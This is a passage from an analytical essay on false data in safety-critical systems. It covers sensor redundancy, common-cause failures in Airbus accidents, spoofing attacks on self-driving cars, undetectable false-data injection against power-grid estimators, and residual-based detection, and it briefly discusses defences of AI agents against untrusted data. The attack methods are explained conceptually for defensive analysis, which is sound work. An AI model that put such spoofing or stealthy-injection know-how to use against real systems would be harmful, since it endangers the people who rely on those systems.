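The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that tracking data in these ways also slows agents so much that it is of limited use where a quick response matters. Labels also spread through groups of agents much as Biba predicted. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this with secrecy labels, which spread in the same way as labels for untrustworthiness. Labels spread least when agents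 could pass data directly to whichever agent needed it. However, linking every pair directly requires 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. Even the best layout couldn't stop the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

These results support the trilemma as a trade-off that varies by task, but contradict the claim that a system can have only two of the three properties. An agent with CaMeL keeps most of its usefulness on some tasks and loses two thirds of it on others. But CaMeL is secure only in the narrower sense. If the program shuts down any cooling unit that overheats, a false temperature reading will still trigger a shutdown. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs. In a safety-critical system, that control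 may be enough for an attack to succeed.

### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signatures are the usual way to secure data in transit. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered authentication on its open signal since July 2025. Each satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code, adds the code to its navigation message, and broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then checks that the code matches and that the key belongs to a series that traces back to a key signed by Galileo's operators. A forger can't produce the right code in time because the key is still secret when the message arrives.

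This would prevent an attacker from planting the kind of false orbital data that some airliners' receivers keep for hours. It works only if the receiver's clock is already roughly right. If the clock is several minutes slow, the receiver could accept a forged message made with a key that is already public.

A more basic limit is that the code authenticates the message, while a receiver works out its position mainly from when the signals arrive. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The signals still pass authentication because the message is unaltered, but the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna, and its clock is late by the length of the delay. A receiver with a good independent clock may notice a long delay but not a very short one.

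An attacker can fool most sensors without replaying genuine signals. If someone holds an ice pack against a thermometer that signs its readings, the false reading still carries a valid signature. The same would be true of a false position from a spoofed GPS receiver.

Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu made this point about sensors in general in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (2018). They describe attacks that use sound, light or radio waves to make a sensor report something that isn't there. The false signal enters before the sensor has produced a reading to sign. Xiao and colleagues divide the causes into two groups. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal outside the intended range, as when a microphone records ultrasound, which people can't hear, as speech. It may also respond to the wrong kind of signal, as when a microphone records a laser as speech or sound disturbs a motion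 sensor.

Raghavan and Schneier contrast AI agents with Boyd's pilots, whose instruments, they say, an enemy could tamper with only through physical access. The difference is smaller than they suggest. Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues review assume an attacker who never touches the sensor, and the airliners' receivers accepted false signals from distant transmitters. Someone attacking a sensor must still be within range and overcome distance and noise, whereas someone who writes a web page can mislead agents anywhere.

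Xiao and colleagues think that securing a sensor perfectly is nearly impossible. If builders had to guarantee true data in every circumstance, they could not use sensors at all. A workable requirement has to name the manipulations that the data must withstand. Fu and Xu themselves recommend designing systems to tolerate untrustworthy components, which is closer to the case for redundancy than to a ban.

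### Parnas on missile defence

Some critics have argued that particular systems can't meet any reasonable standard. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He had long worked on military software and didn't object to it in general. His reasons, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), were properties of this one system:

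- The enemy would decide what the warheads and decoys looked like, so the designers couldn't know what the sensors would have to recognise.
- The enemy could attack the sensors, weapons and communication links, so nobody could predict which of them would be working.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work.
- The battle would be too short for people to find and correct errors in the software.

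Large programs normally become reliable through use, as people find errors and engineers fix them, but the missile shield would have had to work the first time. Parnas argued that a shield nobody could trust would be pointless, because the government would have to keep its other weapons as if the shield didn't exist.

The Eastport Study Group, which advised the same programme, replied later in 1985 that the software was feasible if many stations fought largely on their own. This is a sensible way to limit the spread of errors between stations, but each station would still face unknown decoys in a battle that nobody could rehearse. Parnas also doubted that the stations could manage without sharing data about their targets.

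The United States never built the shield as first planned, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. Defences against short-range rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, have since worked in many real attacks. Operators use these defences often and engineers can improve them between attacks, so their success doesn't refute Parnas's argument. His criteria also don't rule out airliner navigation systems, because crews encounter spoofing every day, usually with time to respond, and manufacturers can correct what goes wrong.

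### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a broader conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve there had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel was designed to go out when the valve was ordered to close, whether or not it actually closed. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, and water kept escaping for more than two hours.

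Perrow blames two properties for such accidents. In a system with complex interactions, failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no way to pause. When a system has both properties, he argues, some combination of small failures will sooner or later defeat the safety devices, and adding more of them makes the interactions more complex. He calls such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

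Perrow also thought that complex systems need operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control so that everyone responds at once in the prescribed way. He believed no organisation could do both.

He sorted such systems into three groups by weighing their potential for catastrophe against the drawbacks of the alternatives. He argued that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine shipping and genetic engineering, and tolerate but improve the rest, including chemical plants and aviation. The verdict on nuclear power depends heavily on how the alternatives are judged, since the fuels that replace it can also kill.

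False data fit Perrow's theory well. For example, the radars at one control centre all took their time from satellites, an interaction nobody had expected. Attackers make the theory more worrying, because someone who understands the system can cause a combination of failures that would take decades to occur by chance.

The theory's main weakness is that Perrow placed systems on his two scales by judgement. Almost any system looks complex once investigators have traced the chain of events behind an accident. Without a way to measure complexity and coupling beforehand, analysts can use the theory to predict that an accident will happen eventually, but not whether to expect one in ten years or in ten thousand. The decision whether to build may depend on that difference.

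### High-reliability organisations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Aircraft land on a short, crowded deck at sea, among fuel and weapons, and the crew is young and constantly changing. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than those conditions would suggest.

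The researchers credited constant training, several people checking each critical step, and a culture that rewarded reporting mistakes. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma. The crew followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when something went wrong, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The researchers found similar habits in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant.

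The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war or even an accidental nuclear explosion, and because good organisation should have been more likely to prevent accidents there than anywhere else.

Sagan found a long series of near-accidents, several of which began with false data. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They were already moving when an officer stopped them. Three days later, radar operators reported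 a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because someone had been running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came into view.

Safety measures sometimes added to the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost the radar and the bomber meant to check on it at the same time, and could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet strike.

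Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. He found that military organisations often failed to learn from these incidents, because officers had reasons to hide them or blame individuals. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual safety and had never claimed that this makes accidents avoidable. His reply narrows the disagreement, but it also weakens the Berkeley studies as an argument for building dangerous systems.

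Neither body of evidence settles how often such systems will fail. Near-accidents show that the protections had gaps, but something also stopped each incident in time, and Sagan couldn't always tell whether it was skill or luck. The Berkeley researchers mostly watched crews in peacetime, when nobody was trying to feed them false data.

The carriers also have more slack than a nuclear alert. An officer who doubts that a landing is safe can wave the aircraft off, and the pilot flies round and tries again. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues point out that, by Perrow's definition, a system with this much slack isn't tightly coupled. The carriers' record is therefore better evidence for building in time to stop and check than for trusting good crews to manage without it.

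## Do redundant sensors fail independently?

The median of five thermometers has a guaranteed accuracy only while at most two of them give false readings, and every guarantee from redundancy depends on a similar limit on the number of false sensors. Supporters of redundancy think designers can make such a limit believable by separating the sensors and building them differently, but sceptics expect a single cause to corrupt too many sensors at once despite these precautions. Where the sceptics are right, extra sensors help little, and the builder has to limit the harm physically or obtain data whose integrity someone can vouch for.

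### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a plant must shut down when its pressure gets too high. Three channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, monitor the pressure, and the plant shuts down if at least two of them call for it. Each channel misses one real emergency in 10,000. The shutdown fails if two channels miss the same emergency. If they fail independently, a particular pair does so once in 100 million emergencies, and there are three pairs:

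3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a technician calibrating them with the same faulty instrument. This cause alone makes the shutdown fail 5 times in a million. Independent failures add less than 3 in 100 million, so the total is about 170 times the original figure.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Failed shutdowns per 100 million emergencies | Compared with full independence |
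|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| 0.03% | 6 | 2 times |
| 1% | 103 | 34 times |
| 5% | 503 | 168 times |
| 10% | 1,002 | 334 times |

A single channel would miss 10,000 of those emergencies. Three independent channels are over 3,000 times better than one, but with a 5% common cause they are only 20 times better. Two more channels would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable them too. An engineer can rely on the independent figure to within a factor of two only after showing that no more than 3 failures in 10,000 have a common cause.

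Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, engineers use a scored checklist to estimate the share of failures that affect redundant channels together. The checklist covers factors such as how far apart the channels are and how much their designs differ, and it gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors. The score is a structured judgement rather than a measurement of the plant.

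Voting offers no protection against an attacker who can reach all three channels at once, so none of these figures applies to that case, and the risk depends on how often someone attacks. If one emergency in 100,000 coincides with such an attack, attacks alone cause 1,000 failed shutdowns per 100 million emergencies, twice as many as the 5% common cause.

### Two sensors that froze together

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany as flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and the crew was checking its systems. An A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its computers use the readings to lower the nose before the aircraft stalls.

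David and Sartorius (2011), who investigated the accident for the French authority, describe it in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to the official report, quoted in Albright (2016), the two sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were normal for cruise and nearly matched, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

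Later, at low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection, which never activated. The stall warning did sound, which shows that the third sensor was working. The captain added power and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and he lost control.

According to satcom.guru (2019), an aviation blog, the two failed sensors outvoted the good one. David and Sartorius write, more cautiously, only that the blockage at identical values "had inhibited the functioning" of the protections. The blog is probably right, because Airbus had foreseen that two wrong sensors could outvote a correct one. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on an accident to a larger Airbus the same autumn, Airbus identified this possibility when it designed the A320 and again for the A330. For the A330,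 it calculated a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the makers of the units that process the readings. Those analyses covered how the units break, and probably did not include rinsing the aircraft as a cause of sensor failure.

The two frozen sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage. Such separation protects against a bird strike on one side, but the same rinse reached both. The blockage was not unique. The US Department of Transportation has published a rule requiring A320-family computers that better detect blocked sensors, "including multiple AOA blockages", and later published another rule, citing reports of multiple blockages as the reason.

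The blocked sensors were only one cause of the accident. The crew also improvised a check at about 4,000 feet that was intended for 14,000 feet, where the captain would have had more time to recover. But the accident still shows that a third sensor helps little once a single cause has affected the other two.

### When the vote is the weak point

In the accident that the Australian report covers, one of the aircraft's three air data units failed while the other two worked normally throughout. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when the faulty unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight control computer pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which, according to ATSB, threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

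Taking the median of the three angles would have ignored the spikes. Airbus had avoided the median because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same direction and outvote the one on the left. The A330's computers therefore averaged one sensor from each side, using the following procedure:

1. The computer compared all three angles 25 times a second.
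2. If one of the two it was averaging strayed too far from the median, it ignored both and used its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, it rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it accepted the next readings without this comparison.

The first spike lasted less than a second, so the computer kept the unit. Another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. It put the angle at 50.6 degrees when the true value was 2.3, and the computer acted on the average, about 26 degrees.

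ATSB also traces the 1.2-second rule to a test flight in December 1991, when the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the procedure to address this common-cause failure, but the redesign introduced a weakness that a single faulty unit exposed 17 years later.

The spare computers had the same flaw. After the first dive, the aircraft's monitoring took control away from the computer that had ordered it, and another computer eventually took over. Less than three minutes later, that computer ordered a second dive because it followed the same procedure. Each computer had two separate channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for each channel. But both teams had worked from the same flawed specification.

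This was the only flight on which the gap is known to have caused a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate within the certification limit for an event of that severity. That is a good record for accidental faults, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks, because two spikes 1.2 seconds apart rarely occur by chance, while an attacker who controlled the timing could produce them deliberately.

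British air traffic control lost a main system and its backup to the same flight plan on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs it, described the failure in a preliminary report that September. An airline had filed a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris in which two waypoints had the same code, one in Normandy and one in North Dakota. The software that works out the British part of each route couldn't process the plan and shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too. Both were out within 20 seconds, and staff had to enter flight plans by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day.

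Nobody had tampered with the plan, and the shutdown was safe because no controller received a false route. But a backup with identical software protects only against a broken computer, because if the input causes the problem, the backup will respond the same way as the first system.

### Programs written separately

If identical copies fail together, one remedy is to have several teams write the program separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students wrote 27 versions without collaborating. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more inputs.

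Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong answer on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in the worst cases eight programs failed together. The programmers had often made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Majority voting still helped. Averaged over every possible trio of the 27 programs, a two-out-of-three vote would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

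Defenders of the method, including its pioneer Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed a strict enough development process. Professionals might well make fewer mistakes in common, so the factor of 19 may not hold for aircraft software. Still, given this experiment, using separate teams is not enough to justify assuming that programs fail independently. Independence has to be measured, which takes an enormous number of tests for highly reliable programs.

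### When more protection means less

Political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that adding guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure. A new guard might be working with thieves. Guards may also watch less carefully if they think a colleague is watching too, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks elsewhere.

If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with 10 guards has a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 100 has a 9.5% chance. Whether the extra guards make the site less safe depends on what one corrupt guard can do alone. If opening the vault takes three guards, most of the added risk disappears.

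Each additional sensor brings a supplier, a delivery chain and software updates through which an attacker might get in, but one false sensor can't do much under a sound majority vote. Sagan's point about complacency applies to the people around the machine. When an A330's computers rejected an air data unit for the rest of a flight, the crew received no message. Pilots could therefore have lost part of their redundancy without knowing it, and would have had no reason to be more careful.

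### Attacks on combined sensors

Self-driving cars combine very different sensors, including cameras, GPS receivers, inertial sensors and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. In some tests, an attacker needed to control only one of them.

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, considered an attacker who has tampered with a single sensor, for example through its supplier, and has no access to the rest of the car. They tested such attacks using recorded drives and a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Falsifying only the camera's data had little effect on safety, but falsifying only the LiDAR's data could cause emergency braking or a collision.

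The difference arose because the software relied almost entirely on LiDAR for distance, even though the car also had a camera. In one fusion method, random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's detections barely affected the software's tracking of other road users, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR's detections made tracking much worse.

Two software changes helped. With a monitor for disagreement between the sensors, attacks that added a fake object succeeded less than 20% of the time. Tracking objects separately with each sensor and combining the results afterwards reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% for all the attacks tested. The way the software mixed the data had removed much of the sensors' independence, and designers could recover it without buying another sensor.

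In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues attacked the Apollo driving software's estimate of a car's position. Apollo combines GPS, inertial sensors and LiDAR, and they falsified only the GPS. In simulations based on recorded drives, using the best attack settings for each drive, they could push the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91%. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rate was still above 80%. The attack works when the LiDAR estimate briefly becomes uncertain and the software gives GPS more weight. As the estimated position drifts, the software starts to reject the correct LiDAR estimate as the outlier, much as the correct sensor on flight 888T was outvoted. The attacker has to stay near the car, know its position and spoof its GPS receiver continuously.

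A single object can also mislead two kinds of sensor at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes objects shaped so that a car's software misses them in both camera and lidar data. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in a simulator the car hit the object in every run. Designing the objects required detailed knowledge of the car's software, which a real attacker might not have. These rates come largely from simulations and recorded data, so they are better evidence of how the software responds than of how easily someone could do this on a road.

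### What different physical principles add

GPS spoofing can't affect a purely inertial unit, so an attacker who wants both to show the same false position needs a second method. If the two methods succeed independently, one 30% of the time and the other 20%, both succeed only 6% of the time. Camera and LiDAR did not fail independently when the same object fooled both. Designers can also make sensors dependent on each other, as they did when they let GPS correct the inertial units in airliners.

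Sensors that work on different physical principles differ mainly in the transducer, the part that turns heat, light or motion into an electrical signal. The amplifiers, converters, cables and power supply behind it are much alike in most sensors. Xiao and colleagues list attacks in which radio waves got in through amplifier wiring, converters and communication cables, so one strong transmitter could in principle disturb several unrelated sensors. Making them all report the same false value would be much harder, so this shared weakness probably threatens availability more than integrity.

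On Flight 888T, a check that used different information revealed a problem that comparing the sensors with each other had missed. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. Once the sensors froze, the two estimates diverged and a message to check the weight appeared. According to Albright's extracts from the official report, the crew didn't notice it.

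### Measuring how much independence is left

Operators could directly measure the share of sensor faults that have a common cause by recording every failure and counting how many affected several sensors at once. They would need large fleets, because such failures are rare. They would also need an outside reference, since two sensors that agree on a wrong value look healthy.

Past failures are a poor guide to attacks. Testers could measure the risk better by attacking a complete vehicle with a stated budget, distance and level of knowledge. They would count how often they could mislead one sensor and, among those successes, how often they also misled enough of the others to defeat the vote. The second proportion would replace the 5% in the shutdown example. If 59 successful attacks on one sensor never spread to a majority, the testers could be 95% confident that the proportion was below 5%.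 Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1% would take 299 such attacks, and below 0.03% almost 10,000.

These counts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures. So testers would have to be free to change their methods, and to restart the count whenever they found a better one.

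## Can manipulation be detected in time?

Even if an attack misleads most of a system's sensors, an operator who notices soon enough can stop acting on their readings. If the error grows by at most v each minute, the alarm comes within T minutes and the response takes another R minutes, then the error never exceeds v × (T + R). In the earlier example of a tank with a frozen level reading, stopping the pump within 10 minutes prevents an overflow, but 20 minutes is too late.

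Supporters of redundancy expect manipulation to be detected quickly, because false data will sooner or later contradict something else the operator knows. Sceptics think a capable attacker can avoid every contradiction. If so, there is no limit to how long the manipulation can go undetected or how much harm it can do.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

Most detectors compare each reading with a model's prediction. The difference, called the residual, is never exactly zero because of noise, so the operator sets a threshold and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds it.

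Suppose a sensor reports once a second and its errors follow the usual bell curve. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations (a measure of the typical error) will produce a false alarm about every six minutes. Raising the threshold to five reduces this to about one every 20 days, but it also lets an attacker falsify a reading by almost five standard deviations, instead of three, without setting off the alarm.

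This test judges each reading separately. A cumulative test also remembers earlier residuals, using a running total S:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − δ)

Here r is the residual and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the residual's normal size. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ, so residuals too small to trigger it individually can still add up to an alarm.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that most earlier research had used the simpler test rather than the cumulative one. They compared the two on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. Only the cumulative test detected an attack in which a pump kept adding acid to the water while reporting that it was off.

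### Why consistent false data pass

The control centre of a power grid estimates the state of the grid from meter readings that arrive from many substations. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, the readings are

z = Hx + e

The vector z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown quantities and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H describes how the readings depend on the unknowns, given the layout of the grid. There are more readings than unknowns, so the computer looks for the estimate x̂ that fits them best:

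x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The computer then calculates the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and raises an alarm if it exceeds τ. Engineers had assumed that bad readings would usually make the residual large, even when several were wrong at once.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can violate this assumption. Suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any set of errors in the unknowns. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

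K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate shifts by exactly c, and the residual does not change. A lower threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones.

In a small example with two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, three equally accurate meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true values of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6, and each meter is off by 0.1.

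| Case | Readings | Estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1, 5.9, 4.1 | 10.07, 5.93 | 0.06 |
| First meter raised by 3 | 13.1, 5.9, 4.1 | 12.07, 6.93 | 1.79 |
| First and third meters raised by 3 | 13.1, 5.9, 7.1 | 13.07, 5.93 | 0.06 |

When only the first meter is false, the three readings are no longer consistent and the residual is 30 times larger. When the third meter is also false by a matching amount, the readings are as consistent as they were before the manipulation, but the estimate of x₁ is wrong by 3. Accurate meters would give the same readings if x₁ were 13, so no calculation that uses only these readings and this model can distinguish the two situations.

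The attacker has to know H and control the right meters, and Liu, Ning and Reiter stress in the longer version of their paper (2011) that neither is easy. The grid's layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns, normally only the control centre knows its current state, and many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced staff might also notice that something is wrong. But an attack can take few meters. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, shifting one chosen unknown by a chosen amount took 10 in most cases.

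The linear model is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues expected attacks based on it to have less effect on large grids. But Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual tests can also fail under the full alternating-current model if the false readings obey its equations.

The grid's defenders can respond by securing some of the meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the smallest set of meters that rules out undetectable changes to the most important unknowns. In the small example, securing the first meter is enough to protect x₁, because any undetectable change to x₁ would have to change that meter's reading. Securing any two of the three meters protects both unknowns. This requires much less than guaranteeing the integrity of every reading, but detection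 still depends on someone being able to guarantee a few of them.

### Slow drift

An attacker who can't make the false data perfectly consistent can introduce the error slowly. If a false position moves away from the true one by 0.5 metres a second, it will be wrong by 300 metres after ten minutes, which is more than the distance between the closest parallel runways at San Francisco (about 230 metres). A sudden jump of 300 metres would be easy to detect. The drift is harder to detect because an airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres a second, so its apparent speed changes by only 0.2%.

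A drift of 0.5 metres a second, or about one nautical mile an hour, is typical of a working inertial unit. If the satellite and inertial positions separate at that rate, the most likely explanation is normal inertial drift. A hybrid unit would then use the false satellite position to adjust the true inertial one.

A cumulative test slows the attacker down. Suppose the detector for a tank predicts each second's level from the previous reading and the known flow. A single-reading test with a threshold of 5 millimetres lets the attacker add almost 5 millimetres of error every second, so the reported level can be almost 30 centimetres too low after one minute. Under a cumulative test with an allowance of 1 millimetre, the attacker can add error up to the threshold once, but after that can add only 1 millimetre a second. Reaching 30 centimetres then takes nearly five minutes. The test doesn't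 limit the total error, which keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts.

### Measuring the worst undetected harm

Researchers often judge detectors by the share of attacks they catch, but that share depends on which attacks the researchers test. Urbina and colleagues first attacked the acidity control of their water plant in several simple ways, and their cumulative test caught every attack. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold and always stays just below the threshold, which makes the detection rate zero by definition.

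They therefore proposed two other measurements: how far an undetected attacker can push a dangerous quantity per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold limits the attacker more but makes false alarms more frequent, so each detector has a curve of possible settings. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

In the acidity test, the attacker wanted to push the water's pH below 5, a level that damages filters and pipes. With a linear model of the plant, the attacker could do this in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed it to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely. In these results, false alarms also occurred every few minutes or more often, which control room operators would not tolerate for long.

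Detection worked better on the same plant's storage tank. The tank's controller closes the inlet at 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. When the test checked each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were constant. When a cumulative test was set to give one false alarm every 170 minutes, none of the undetected attacks caused a spill.

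The tank is easier to protect than the aircraft because the attack can last only a limited time. The false level starts at 0.5 metres and has to rise, and the controller closes the inlet when the false level reaches 0.8. If water flows in steadily, the real level can reach 1.1 metres by then only if the false level rises at most half as fast, so the detector only has to detect a very large error in the rate. An aircraft's false position has no such limit, so a small error in its rate of change can keep accumulating.

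Anand and colleagues show that harm can also occur where there is no sensor. In their example of seven connected reservoirs, only the first has a level sensor, but the operator cares about the level in the sixth. False pump commands disturb the sixth reservoir substantially while keeping the first below its alarm threshold. Adding a sensor to the sixth reservoir would help much more than improving the threshold.

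The worst undetected harm is still difficult to calculate for large systems. Anand and colleagues report that the running time of most methods grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number makes the calculation take at least eight times as long. The Swedish power grid has about 3,100 state variables. Most methods also assume a linear system, and those for nonlinear systems generally leave out the requirement that the attacker avoid an alarm. The worst-case figure is therefore most useful for a single tank or control loop, and hardest to obtain for the large connected systems where cascades are most worrying.

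### When most alarms are false

Suppose an attack is under way during one hour in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacked hours but gives a false alarm in 0.1% of normal ones. Over a million hours, it catches 99 of the 100 attacked hours and gives about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 normal ones. Only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 alarms are real.

Detecting every attack would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of all alarms real. That share also depends heavily on how common attacks are.

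| Hours under attack | Real alarms per million hours | False alarms per million hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

A crew flying near a conflict zone is in the situation shown in the last row and should normally believe the alarm. The operator of a water plant that has never been attacked is in the situation shown in the first row, or a worse one, and may also have many detectors. If 100 detectors each give a false alarm in 0.1% of hours, independently of one another, about 9.5% of hours will have at least one false alarm.

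Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, because a rate such as 0.1% can sound low even if the detector makes decisions so often that false alarms are frequent. By that measure, their tank result looks less practical, with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or more than eight a day. If one hour in 10,000 is under attack, there are about 3,500 false alarms for every attacked hour. The 170-minute figure also comes from an attack-free run of only eight hours, so it is based on about three false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that a cumulative test can limit the harm to a tank, but weaker evidence that operators could tolerate the false alarms at the setting needed to do so.

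### Detection in aircraft

Airliners already compare satellite data with data from other sensors. In the August 2026 Boeing presentation *GNSS RFI*, Murphy explains that engineers designed these cross-checks for signal failures and that their effectiveness is "unquantified for spoofing". Many aircraft functions use the satellite time and date without any cross-check. Murphy also warns that spoofing can produce misleading guidance without alerting the crew.

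The manufacturer made this admission almost three years after the present wave of spoofing began. It means that nobody can yet put a number on T for an airliner, though the cross-checks may still work. Without that number, the formula at the start of this section gives no limit.

Boeing has data on interference that its aircraft detected. Between June 2024 and May 2025, monitoring software on 886 aircraft covered 305,510 flights and recorded satellite-navigation problems on 90,532 of them, or about 30%. In 72% of the affected flights the problem was a loss of signal, which is easy to notice. Errors in position or altitude accounted for 19%, and errors in date or time for 9%. About 92% of affected flights recovered before landing, compared with 77% of those with date or time errors.

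The monitor counts events such as a sudden shift in position. It might miss a slow, consistent drift, so these figures can't show how much spoofing goes unnoticed. Airliners are also not the target of today's spoofing, so the senders have little reason to hide it from them. A detector that catches nearly all of this spoofing could still miss an attack designed to deceive a particular aircraft.

### Replayed readings

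Attackers have used this kind of deception outside the laboratory. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security researcher Ralph Langner describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves, so the plant looked normal to its operators.

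Replayed readings pass a residual test when a plant is running steadily, because they were recorded from that plant in normal operation. The attacker doesn't need a mathematical model of the plant to produce them. But a replay can be detected when conditions change, for example if an operator opens a valve and the pressure reading doesn't respond.

### Detectors based on machine learning

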